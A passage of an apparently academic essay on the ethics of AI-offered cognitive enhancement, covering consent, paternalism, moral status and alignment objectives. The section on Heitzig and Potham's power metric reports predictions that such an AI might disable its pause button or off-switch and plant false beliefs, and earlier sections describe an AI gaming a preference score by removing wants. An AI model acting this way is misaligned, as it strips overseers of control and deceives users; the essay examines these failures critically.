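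California's consumer privacy law offers a model. It generally forbids a business to refuse service or charge more because a customer has used her privacy rights, but it allows price differences that reflect the value of her data. A similar exception for enhancement would need monitoring. The AI might honestly calculate that enhanced patients cost less to treat and offer them a discount, and if the discount were large enough, Ben could no longer afford treatment. The price of services that people can't do without should not depend on enhancement. The AI would not owe Ben services that only enhanced people need, such as implant maintenance.

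Ben also needs to understand what is happening around him. Suppose the town used to publish a twelve-page summary of its building plans, and now publishes a 900-page model that enhanced residents can read over breakfast. Ben can still join the discussion, but he can't follow it. The AI could write a version for him that includes the main objections as well as the case in favour, and have someone else check that it leaves out nothing important. It could then ask Ben to explain the plan back, as a good doctor would. The enhanced residents would have to wait while he read it, which is a real burden on them. If Ben couldn't follow any explanation of some part of the plan, the AI should tell him so, and describe what would change on his street and who was against it.

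The AI should also stop repeating an offer that Ben has declined. Suppose he is settled in his refusal, but on any given day there is a 5 per cent chance that he is tired or discouraged enough to say yes. If the AI asks him every week for a year, and each occasion is independent, the chance that he says yes at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Ben would have refused on about 95 per cent of days, but an AI that kept asking would almost certainly get a yes. Even asking once a year for ten years would give it a 40 per cent chance. The process is biased because the AI can ask again after a no but stops after a yes, and a yes to the permanent stages can't be undone. So after a refusal, the AI should raise the subject again only if Ben has said that he wants reminders, or if it learns something that bears on his own reasons. If he refused because of a risk of seizures and a new version has removed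 that risk, he would probably want to know, but a new survey of satisfied users would not be reason enough to ask again.

Even when the AI stops mentioning the offer, it should keep it open on the same terms and let Ben find it easily when he wants it. If Ben could accept only until Friday, he might do so from fear of losing the chance, and he would have to decide before he had seen how Clara got on. The AI can't always promise to keep the offer open on the same terms, because a treatment may work less well at seventy than at forty, or the AI may run short of what it needs to provide it. The AI should tell Ben about deadlines of that kind. Setting a deadline to hurry him is pressure, and so is offering a bonus for accepting early.

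These measures would make refusing easier in most of Ben's life, but they wouldn't affect the promotion. He would still drop from 5 to 2 if Clara accepted and he didn't.

### Whether compensation is fair to those who accept

One remedy would be for the people who gain to compensate Ben for his loss. The obvious objection is that Clara has done nothing wrong. Someone who opens a better bakery doesn't have to compensate the baker across the road for his lost customers. If everyone who improved had to pay those who didn't, few people would bother to improve, and Ben would be charging Clara for his own choice.

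The objection is right about much of what Ben might claim. He has no case for compensation because he lacks Clara's memory, any more than someone who stays at home can charge his neighbour for her holiday. At most, he can ask to be no worse off than he was before the AI made its offers. With that limit, the effect of a compensation rule depends on the kind of gain:

| Kind of gain | Ben's loss if only Clara accepts | Clara's score after making it up | Likely result of the rule |
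|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positional | 3 | 4 | Neither accepts, and both stay at 5 |
| Partly positional | 1 | 6 | Clara accepts, and Ben can join her or stay at 5 |
| Shared | None | 7 | The rule changes nothing |

In the first row, accepting alone would leave Clara with less than the 5 she started with, so she has no reason to do it. If she did, Ben would do better to refuse and take the payment (5) than to accept too (4). The rule therefore stops the race, and nobody pays anything. In the second row, Clara can pay Ben and still be better off. Ben would gain more by accepting (6) than by taking the payment (5), so he won't refuse just for the money, but if he has other reasons to refuse, he can afford to act on them. The rule is a burden only where Clara's gain would have come at Ben's expense.

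The baker's case is different because her customers get better bread. If Clara's memory also helped everyone who visited the archive, their benefit would belong in the sum, and it could outweigh Ben's loss even in the first row. It would then be fairer for the archive to compensate him than for Clara to. Each person also gives up less when more people share the compensation. If ninety people in a workplace of a hundred accepted, and each of the ten refusers lost 3 points, each of the ninety would have to give up only a third of a point.

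Nobody can measure these losses precisely. Ben might have missed the promotion anyway, and he has a motive to deny it. Changing the contest would often be simpler than compensating the losers, for example by promoting people on the quality of their work over several years rather than on a timed test of recall.

People who refuse enhancement can't keep some jobs on the old terms, because the burden would fall on others who had no part in the choice. Suppose that enhanced surgeons lose one patient in a hundred in a certain operation and other surgeons lose two. If Ben were a surgeon, keeping him in post would mean one more death for every hundred operations he performed. His patients should not have to bear that risk so that he can refuse enhancement. The hospital could owe him notice, retraining and an income in the meantime, but not his job as a surgeon. It should still set its standard by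 results rather than by enhancement, so if Ben loses only one patient in a hundred with the memory he was born with, it has no reason to ask whether he is enhanced.

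## The moral and political standing of unenhanced people

A hospital that judges surgeons by results might take Ben's job away, but he would keep all his rights as a citizen. Once most people were enhanced, though, they might question whether he should still vote, sign contracts or manage his own money. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler considered whether they could be right to restrict him. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise his answer as a tentative yes.

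### Wikler's argument

Wikler accepts that people have always differed in mental ability. Equal civil status is a claim about how to treat competent adults, and societies often deny it to others. They may stop adults with cognitive impairments from voting, making certain financial decisions or moving about freely. Wikler imagines a large population whose minds surpass an ordinary adult's by as much as hers surpasses the minds of people under such restrictions. His argument runs roughly like this:

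1. A society may restrict the liberty of adults who are not competent to run their own affairs.
2. Whether an adult is competent depends on how demanding life in that society is.
3. An enhanced majority could make life far more demanding.
4. Ordinary adults might then be unable to cope, as some adults with cognitive impairments are now.
5. So the majority could rightly restrict the liberty of ordinary adults for their own good.

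Even a soft paternalist, who never overrides a competent person's voluntary choice, could accept this conclusion, because Ben would no longer count as competent.

The first premise is easiest to accept when applied to one decision at a time. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, an article from a period when that term was standard, questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship gives people more freedom while keeping the protection they need. For example, a guardian might handle someone's investments but leave her to decide where to live. Voting law has gone further. In 2006 Britain abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could make him legally unable to vote. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary for automatically taking the vote from a man under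 partial guardianship. So even if Ben couldn't manage some decisions, it wouldn't follow that he should lose his civil liberties in general.

The second premise depends on how a society decides who is competent. Suppose we could score reasoning on a single scale. Ben scores 100, today's median, and adults who score below 60 count as incompetent. Most people then accept enhancement, and the median rises to 170.

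| How society sets the line | Line today | Line after enhancement | Ben, at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed score | 60 | 60 | Competent |
| At 60 per cent of the median | 60 | 102 | Incompetent |
| At what ordinary life demands | 60 | Depends on what the majority builds | Depends |

Setting the line for competence relative to other people's abilities gives absurd results. Ben would lose control of his bank account once enough strangers accepted enhancement, even though he managed it as well as before. And if a disease lowered the median to 50, the line would drop to 30, and people who are now easy to defraud would count as competent without becoming any less vulnerable.

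Wikler's argument is more plausible if the line for competence depends on what life demands, just as someone who drives safely on a farm track may be unfit to drive in Paris. Den Hartogh (2016) points out in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that assessors normally use a sliding scale of risk, so the line isn't strictly fixed in present practice either. But a standard that depends on the task doesn't change merely because other people do the task better.

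### Who makes life demanding

There is some support for the third premise. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* suggests that advanced societies already need more and more cognitive capacity to manage complex processes. For example, an adult who couldn't read could farm and trade without much trouble two centuries ago, but today she would struggle with a letter from her bank.

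But few people would conclude that she needs a guardian. The United States banned literacy tests for voters nationwide in 1970, and Indian ballots carry a symbol for each candidate so that people who can't read can vote. Societies partly choose how demanding to be. If a council put its only entrance at the top of a staircase, it couldn't call people in wheelchairs unfit to attend its meetings. Likewise, if an enhanced majority made voting or banking too hard for Ben when it could have kept a simpler way of doing them, it couldn't call him unfit to vote or bank.

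Douglas (2015) describes an opposing argument in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*. We usually think ordinary adults may set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. So it might seem that much more capable beings may set up institutions that ordinary people can't understand, even though this would shut ordinary people out of political life.

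This argument has some force. If a very complicated system of government prevented wars and epidemics, giving it up so that Ben could follow it would be a lot to ask of everyone, and Ben benefits from it too. But a right to build such a system doesn't include a right to exclude him from it. He can have a say without understanding how it works, just as most voters today can't check a dam's engineering but can still say whether they want their valley flooded.

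Wikler's argument therefore supports a much narrower conclusion. Ben might be unable to understand some decisions even with patient help, such as whether to sign a contract whose terms change every second. Someone might have to make those decisions for him, or forbid anyone to offer him such a contract.

### Competence, votes and moral status

Wikler's argument concerns what Ben may decide. It doesn't show that he matters less. We need to keep apart three questions about his standing:

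| Standing | What it settles | Someone who lacks it today |
|---|---|---|
| Legal competence | Whether he may make a particular decision himself | An adult with advanced dementia who wants to sell her house |
| Political rights | Whether he has a say in rules that bind everyone | A foreign resident, in most national elections |
| Moral status | Whether his interests and rights count, and how much | A rock |

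A ten-year-old can't sell a house or vote, but killing her is as wrong as killing a professor. Likewise, if Ben lost control of his pension, that would be no reason to care less about his pain.

The case for limiting Ben's vote is that he would make mistakes that harm everybody. Suppose a question has one right answer, and enhanced voters find it 80 per cent of the time and ordinary voters 60 per cent. If they err independently, a majority of three enhanced voters is right with probability

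0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%.

If Ben and another ordinary voter join them with equal votes, the figure falls to 87 per cent. In 1861 Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, a milder remedy than exclusion. But in this example, the weights that make the group right most often are so unequal that Ben and the other ordinary voter could still vote but could never change the result.

The calculation assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Enhanced voters who had all gone through the same five stages might share a blind spot, and a thousand of them would then judge little better than one. Many political questions, such as whether a town should build a bypass or a library, also depend partly on what residents want, so a cleverer voter could not answer them for everyone else. And a vote, like consent, is more than evidence, because it gives Ben a say over rules he will have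 to obey and gives politicians a reason to consider him when they write them.

### When Ben's decisions affect enhanced people

Ben's case is weaker when he has power over a particular person. Suppose an enhanced accountant stands trial for a fraud so complex that ordinary jurors can't follow the evidence. She has a right to jurors who can follow it. American federal courts already require jurors to understand English, for a similar reason. The court could test whether each juror follows a summary of the evidence, and Ben should serve if he passes.

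Driving raises the same issue on a larger scale. If ordinary drivers had four times as many crashes as enhanced ones, other road users could reasonably object, and Mill's harm principle would allow a stricter driving test. But there may be a remedy that lets Ben keep his licence. Some Amish drivers in Minnesota refused on religious grounds to attach the standard orange triangle to their horse-drawn buggies. In 1990 the state's Supreme Court let them use reflective tape and a lantern instead, because Minnesota had not shown that these were less safe. Ben might similarly accept a car that brakes automatically.

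Ben could also harm enhanced people with his vote. If people who refused enhancement were in the majority, they might vote to ban it, and Ana would lose a choice about her own mind. A constitution could make equal votes safer for both of them by preventing Ben's side from forbidding enhancement to competent adults merely because it disapproves, and preventing Ana's side from requiring it.

### Whether greater ability brings higher moral status

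The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement can't raise anyone above the moral status of a person. He understands a person as a being who can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable. On his view, having this capacity is a threshold, and all beings who meet it have equal status however well they use the capacity. Improving it would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we don't rank their lives by that ability.

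McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, is less sure. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most capable animals. He denies that people are strictly inviolable, since most of us would allow the killing of one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others. If "enough" means a thousand ordinary people, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, and that saving 2,000 ordinary people might be needed to justify killing one supra-person.

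McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements to abilities we already have. But he points out that self-consciousness and acting on reasons seem to have emerged as simpler abilities found in animals improved together, so further improvement might produce something else new. A supra-person might, for example, experience another being's feelings directly while reflecting on them from her own point of view. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is a single threshold, with all animals below it and us above it.

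Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, goes further and argues that higher statuses probably exist. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between "strong" thresholds, above which no improvement affects status, and "weak" thresholds, above which moderate improvements don't affect it but very large ones might. A Spanish school, for example, uses weak thresholds when it puts students of somewhat different ability in the same intermediate class and sends much better ones to the advanced class. The equality we observe among people is compatible with either kind of threshold, because nobody has yet gone far beyond the human range.

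One objection to the idea of a moral status higher than that of persons is that nobody can say what it takes to have it. Agar replies that we should expect this, because a being who fully understood the higher form of reasoning it requires would already be capable of that reasoning. He thinks we should therefore defer to sincere beings with better minds, as students defer to mathematicians. He also expects those beings to find a higher status. We already know of three levels of moral status: those of rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. He thinks it would be surprising if the unlimited range of possible minds above ours contained no others.

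The induction is weak, as Agar partly concedes. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can act on reasons and answer for what they do. These are new kinds of capacity, and we can't infer a third from these two. Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics. Mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, whereas enhanced people would gain a great deal from a finding that they matter more than Ben. If they couldn't explain the finding to him, he couldn't tell whether it was correct or a mistake that favored them.

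Ana's five stages would not raise this problem unless they did much more than the AI has described. They would improve her memory and reasoning, and even McMahan doubts that improving capacities she already has would be enough to raise it.

### Whether creating higher beings would wrong those left behind

Agar thinks we should avoid creating beings of higher moral status than ours, whom he calls post-persons. He assumes they would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires. But morality might permit them to use us for large enough benefits, just as we allow experiments on monkeys that we would never allow on people. He doesn't expect us to share much in those benefits, since nobody would put a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. We have no duty to create post-persons, so we can avoid these losses by not creating them. If someone did create them, ordinary people's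 complaint would be against the creators. Agar thinks even a moderate risk is enough to make cognitive enhancement of that degree wrong.

Douglas (2012) replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that the comparison with monkeys doesn't fit Agar's own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone, since people often mistreat animals. We would need to know how monkeys would fare among people who always treated them justly and compensated them as morality required. Those monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people.

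Douglas adds that even an uncompensated harm might be outweighed. He imagines a god deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would suffer for it, but the people would often have rich lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. Post-persons' lives might be richer still, and those who became post-persons would benefit.

This second reply is less convincing for Ben, who, unlike the animals in Douglas's example, can understand the proposal and object to it. If an AI created beings who could permissibly sacrifice him, it would take away a protection he now has, and their living well would not show that he had agreed. Still, Agar's conclusion is only as strong as his case that higher statuses exist. An AI unsure whether they do could continue with enhancements like Ana's and hold back from anything meant to create a new kind of mind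 until ordinary people had a say.

### Declining to rank people

Buchanan's threshold raises the question of why, if the capacity to act on reasons gives people their status, those who have more of it don't have higher status. John Rawls compared the relevant property to being inside a circle, since points near the edge are just as much inside as points at the center. The political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) defends this approach in *Basic Equality Revisited*, but it needs a reason for considering only whether someone is inside the circle.

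In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Ian Carter (2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque, attending only to their outward features as agents. He calls this "opacity respect". *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* describes it as "evaluative abstinence", a refusal to act on evaluations of people's basic capacities as agents. For example, a registrar who marries two adults doesn't ask which of them reasons better, and it would be insulting if she did, even if her estimate were correct.

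An AI that offers enhancement seems bound to break this rule, because before it accepts Ana's consent it has to find out whether she can make the decision. It could come close to following the rule by checking only what the decision requires. It would ask her to explain the permanent stages in her own words and record that she had passed, without keeping a score. It should not scan her brain to learn how well she reasons in general. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) proposes a right to mental privacy, which is another reason against such scans.

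The AI will still notice a lot about Ana's mind by talking to her. That need not be disrespectful, because the AI has to abstain only from certain uses of its evaluations. It must not explain less to Ben because it thinks he is slower, though it may explain more if he asks. Designing an enhancement for Ana will take a detailed assessment of her memory, but she can ask for one, as people ask an optician to test their eyes. Publicly announcing assessments that people hadn't asked for would be treating them quite differently.

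How far the rule extends is open to dispute. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) distinguishes a version that binds only the state from one that also binds individuals, though less strictly. Either version allows Ana to grade her pupils' essays. An AI that ran clinics and controlled access to enhancement would have power over people much as a state does, so the state's stricter duties seem right for it. In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett uses the idea to argue against coercive interventions on offenders' brains, and the same argument would protect Ben.

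### Communities that refuse

Refusing would be easier for Ben if he lived among others who had refused. The best-known legal case about such a community is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three Amish fathers took their children out at fourteen or fifteen, after the eighth grade, because they believed that high school would draw them away from their religion. The state fined each father five dollars.

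The Court sided with the fathers. It noted that the Amish had supported themselves for centuries and trained their teenagers in farming and housekeeping, and it thought that another year or two of school would add little. But it said that a purely philosophical objection to modern life would not have been enough, and that the result might have been different if the parents' choice had endangered the children's health or safety or placed a significant burden on society.

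A village of refusers could not simply rely on this case. Ben's reasons aren't religious, and it seems unfair for the law to protect a believer's way of life but not his. Adults should be able to refuse enhancement for any reason, because they are deciding about their own minds. A community needs a stronger justification when its choices burden other people. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to exempt an Amish employer from social security taxes, partly because an exemption would have imposed his faith on his employees.

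Children are the most likely to be harmed. One justice in *Yoder* partially dissented because only one of the children had told the court what she wanted. A child who leaves an Amish farm at eighteen without a high-school education can still catch up, but if the enhancement works only in a young brain, a child who leaves Ben's village might find a world built for enhanced minds when she is too old to be enhanced.

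The village's parents could refuse enhancement for their children and still leave them able to leave the village. They would have to teach the children about life outside, let them meet enhanced people, and give each child a chance to speak privately with an adviser before any opportunity closed. Society outside would have duties too. The more it demanded of ordinary adults, the more the parents' refusal would harm their children. Keeping a place for people like Ben would therefore also make it easier to let his village bring up its own children.

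### Measured against the AI

The AI might score 10,000 on the scale where Ben scores 100 and enhanced people score 170. If competence required at least 60 per cent of the AI's ability, the threshold would be 6,000. Ben and his enhanced neighbours would all fall far below it, so the gap between them would hardly matter.

If someone would restrict Ben's liberties because he is far less capable than she is, the same reasoning would let a far more capable AI restrict hers. She could accept that and conclude that the AI should govern everybody, but then she would have no claim to govern Ben herself. If she thinks she would keep her liberties beside such an AI, she has to give up the relative standard.

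That doesn't yet establish a threshold that Ben can meet. A line at 150 would be just as fixed as a line at 60, and it would include her and exclude him. To defend the lower line, we have to explain what changes at 60. Around that point on this invented scale, people become able to understand the main decisions in their lives, act on reasons and answer for what they do. Nothing comparable happens at 150, unless the enhanced majority has arranged society so that it does.

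McMahan's suspicion applies here as well, since both Ben and his neighbours would find it convenient if the only threshold that mattered were one they had all passed. This convenience is not evidence that they are right, but it gives enhanced people a practical reason to agree to the lower threshold, because a rule that protected Ben from them would also protect them from any mind more capable than their own.

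## Building these requirements into an AI system

A rule can protect Ben from more capable minds only if someone builds it into them. Designers could build an AI to give people what they want, give them as many options as possible, or pursue good outcomes within fixed limits on how it may change minds. Each design would treat Ana and Ben differently.

### Satisfying preferences

Most alignment methods infer what people want from their choices or ratings and train the system to provide it. This seems to respect autonomy, because the system serves the person's aims rather than its designers'.

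A problem arises when the AI can change those aims. Suppose Ana has ten wants, and the AI can satisfy six of them. If its score is the share of her wants that it satisfies, it gets 60 per cent. It could work for years on the other four, or it could reach 100 per cent much sooner by using one stage of the enhancement to remove them. Scoring the number of satisfied wants instead of the share would remove this incentive but create another, since the AI could raise its score by giving her new wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire to drink tap water.

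Even an AI that didn't try to change Ana's wants would have to decide which of them to serve. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, the long-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. Ana may want to stay in bed this Sunday and also be committed to going to church. A system that learns from her behaviour will most readily learn whichever want she acts on. Her ratings aren't a safe guide either. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might disempower them, and that such conversations had become more common over time.

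One repair is to keep the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask before it acts, an approach researchers call an assistance game. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that this method assumes each person has a true set of preferences for the AI to discover. If the AI's treatments help form Ana's preferences, some of what it discovers may be its own influence on her.

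### Maximising options

An AI could instead ignore what Ana wants and increase what she is able to do. A well-known measure of this is "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *A* is her action, *S′* is the state that results, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that she takes action *a*. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S′*) is how much someone who saw only the result would learn, on average, about what she had done:

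*I*(*A*; *S′*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s′*|*a*) log₂[*p*(*s′*|*a*) ÷ *p*(*s′*)]

The sum runs over all actions and results. Taking the maximum means choosing the most informative mix of actions. If four actions lead reliably to four different outcomes, the best mix uses each a quarter of the time, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her actions don't affect the outcome, her empowerment is zero. With two buttons that each work 90 per cent of the time and otherwise do what the other should do, it is about 0.53 bits.

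Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach four outcomes. Ana accepts enhancement and can then reach 16. Ben declines and can then reach only two, because employers now prefer enhanced staff.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 4 bits |
| After | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | 5 bits |

An AI that maximises the total will go ahead, although Ben loses half of his options without anyone having touched him.

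This AI has no reason to make Ana contented, which is an advantage over one that satisfies preferences. But it has no reason to protect her faith either, as long as she can still reach 16 outcomes. It also treats all outcomes alike, so it scores a choice between 16 colours of wallpaper at 4 bits and a choice between four careers at only 2.

Ben's refusal is even less secure. Suppose that one of his four outcomes is keeping the mind he has, which is the one thing he asked for. If the AI enhanced him by force, he would lose that outcome but might gain access to 16 others, which would raise his empowerment from 2 bits to 4.

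### Making inequality count against a gain

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) keep the idea of options but change how an AI measures and combines them. For each of many possible goals, the AI estimates the probability *V* that a person would reach it, given her limited reasoning and what other people are likely to do. It squares these probabilities and adds them to get *X*, and her power is log₂ *X* bits. Squaring favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives an *X* of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives only 4 × (½)² = 1. Someone who can reach any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, as before.

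The AI's reward at each moment is then

*U* = −(Σ 1/*X*)^*η*

where the sum runs over people, and *η* is a number slightly above 1 that discourages the AI from trading power now against power later. The AI wants the sum to be small. For Ana and Ben it is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 before the enhancement and 1/16 + ½ ≈ 0.56 afterwards, so the AI leaves things as they are. No improvement for Ana could change this, because Ben's part alone is already 0.5 and hers can't fall below zero.

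Ben could still lose some options, however. If he kept three of his four, the sum would fall to about 0.40 and the AI would go ahead. His protection also weakens as more people benefit. If his colleague Clara also goes from four options to 16, as Ana does, the sum falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and the AI goes ahead even though Ben loses half of his options.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive a similar objective from explicit axioms and leave the strength of its aversion to inequality as a parameter, *ξ*. Each person then contributes 1/*X*^*ξ* to the sum, and the 2025 objective used *ξ* = 1. They prove that taking away a person's last choice between two options can't be made up by gains to *k* others who also start with two, provided that

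*k* ≤ 2^*ξ* − 1.

With *ξ* = 1, the objective protects Ben's last choice against gains to one other person. Protecting that choice against gains to a million people would require a *ξ* of about 20. Any *ξ* below about 0.69 would let the AI enhance Ana in the original example. The axioms fix the form of the objective, but somebody still has to choose *ξ*, which determines how much Ben's loss matters.

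The objective also gives the AI a reason to improve people's minds, because their power depends on how well they choose. Heitzig and Potham model this with a number, *β*, that is higher the more reliably a person picks the action that serves her goal. In a simple case, the best number of options to offer her is about e^*β* − 1, which is 6 if *β* is 2 and 19 if *β* is 3. An AI that raised Ana's *β* could offer her more options without overwhelming her.

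Some of the behaviour they predict would suit Ana. The AI would sometimes ask her to confirm an order, particularly if it couldn't undo the result. In one worked example, where a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it would wait for an order and one confirmation before acting. But it might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, and it might disable its pause button if it thought people would lose too much without its help. Ana would then be unable to stop the AI when it was most convinced that it was helping her.

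Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated world, where a locked door stood between a person and the place she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way, without knowing where she wanted to go. This kind of help is attractive because it leaves the decision to the person. However, the simulation had only one person, and she had no way to refuse the help.

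By design, the AI does not know people's actual goals, because goals change and are hard to infer. It therefore gives Ben's refusal no special weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could learn which goals people are likely to have and give those goals more weight. Ben's wish to stay as he is would then count for more, but enough new options could still outweigh it.

### Fixed limits on changing minds

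*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, takes the third approach. Its model tracks the world, a person's preferences and her beliefs over time, all of which can change in response to what the AI does. The model also separates the AI's action from how the AI presents it. In Ana's case, the action would be a stage of the enhancement, and the presentation would be the wording of the offer. The AI estimates her well-being over the whole period and tries to improve it, using only policies that stay within certain limits.

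Four of the five limits described earlier have a formula. The fifth, on keeping a person's options open when the AI is unsure what she wants, is stated only in words.

The limit on influence is the most relevant to enhancement. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences Ana is expected to have with the AI and those she would have under some baseline. The sum of Δ(*t*) over time must stay within a budget, and each Δ(*t*) must stay below a maximum. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size. With a maximum of 5 points, the AI could shift Ana's preferences by 4 points overnight but could not let them drift by one point a year for six years. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each Δ with the one before.

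The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step, so an AI short of budget would have a reason to put off Ana's enhancement until she was old. Over forty years, a 4-point change in the first year uses 160 points, while the same change at the start of the thirty-ninth year uses 8.

The limit on conflict between short-term wants and deeper values could even lead the AI to weaken her faith. If her religion often clashes with her wish for a free Sunday, the AI can reduce the conflict by weakening either one. Only the limit on influence would protect her faith, and how well would depend on numbers that nobody has chosen.

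Kanwal and Tran say they leave it to others to decide how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much change to allow and what to use as the baseline. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, but no human tutor could give Ana the memory she is being offered. The AI could hardly talk to her if no change were allowed, but it could change almost anything about her if the limit were high enough.

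None of the five limits requires permission. An AI could improve Ben's memory while he slept, leave his values nearly as they were, and satisfy every limit if he was pleased when he found out. The designers would have to add a rule that the AI may not alter anyone's brain without valid consent. In one respect, this rule is easier to apply than a limit on influence, because it concerns the AI's own act and can be applied without predicting what Ben will come to want.

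This needs to be a rule rather than a penalty. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026), a paper about chatbots, scores replies on a single scale. Helpfulness and support for autonomy add to a reply's score, while dependency and coercion subtract from it. Choosing replies partly by this score raised the score by 0.25 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by 0.07 compared with training on people's preferences. This scoring is a sensible way to handle small trade-offs in conversation, such as whether to reassure an anxious user for the third time. But it wouldn't reliably protect Ben's refusal because, as described earlier, a large enough benefit outweighs a penalty.

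Even with a fixed rule, the AI has to judge whether Ana has understood the permanent stages and whether its own wording produced her answer. Outsiders would need to check these judgments as well as the enhancement itself.

### What developers ask of their models

AI developers already publish rules for how their models should treat people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over their protection. It should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it should take it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

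Anthropic considers dependence on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write the code. This test works well unless a stage of the enhancement has itself made the person comfortable with depending on the AI.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on specific prohibitions. Its 2025 versions tell models not to pursue their own agenda by manipulating users or by concealing or selectively emphasising relevant facts. That would rule out telling Ana only about the ten teachers who flourished. A revision in October 2025 also discouraged behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. When someone is in immediate danger, the model should try to prevent harm without being "prescriptive about the solution" (quoted in *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

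Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy and above finishing a task, according to THE Journal (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. These rules would stop an AI from disabling its own pause button, but a model that accepts every order to stop could still persuade Ana never to give one.

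None of these rules covers how far an AI may alter a user's brain. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover influence through conversation, and Microsoft's main rules cover people's control over the model. Some would carry over easily, since an AI that may not bypass Ana's reason with words should not bypass it with a device. But a ban on flattery doesn't help decide how much of her response to prayer she may lose. An enhancement system might also fall outside the rules, since Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written for general-access models and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

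Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match the document. Ahmed and colleagues checked older models against their developers' rules, using each developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic's model complied in 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. The Anthropic rules were from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about today's models.

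Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on immediate danger required models to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer. They blame the wording of the rule, which the judges applied too literally. An AI could apply a rule against changing Ana's values just as literally and take it to forbid a good argument about God.

### How models perform

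In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future through her own actions. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote and screened 500 requests from imaginary users. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

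| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual value and acting on it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
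| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

No company's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's were the best at leaving decisions to users, with 59.5 per cent, and the worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1 per cent. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. On social boundaries, versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

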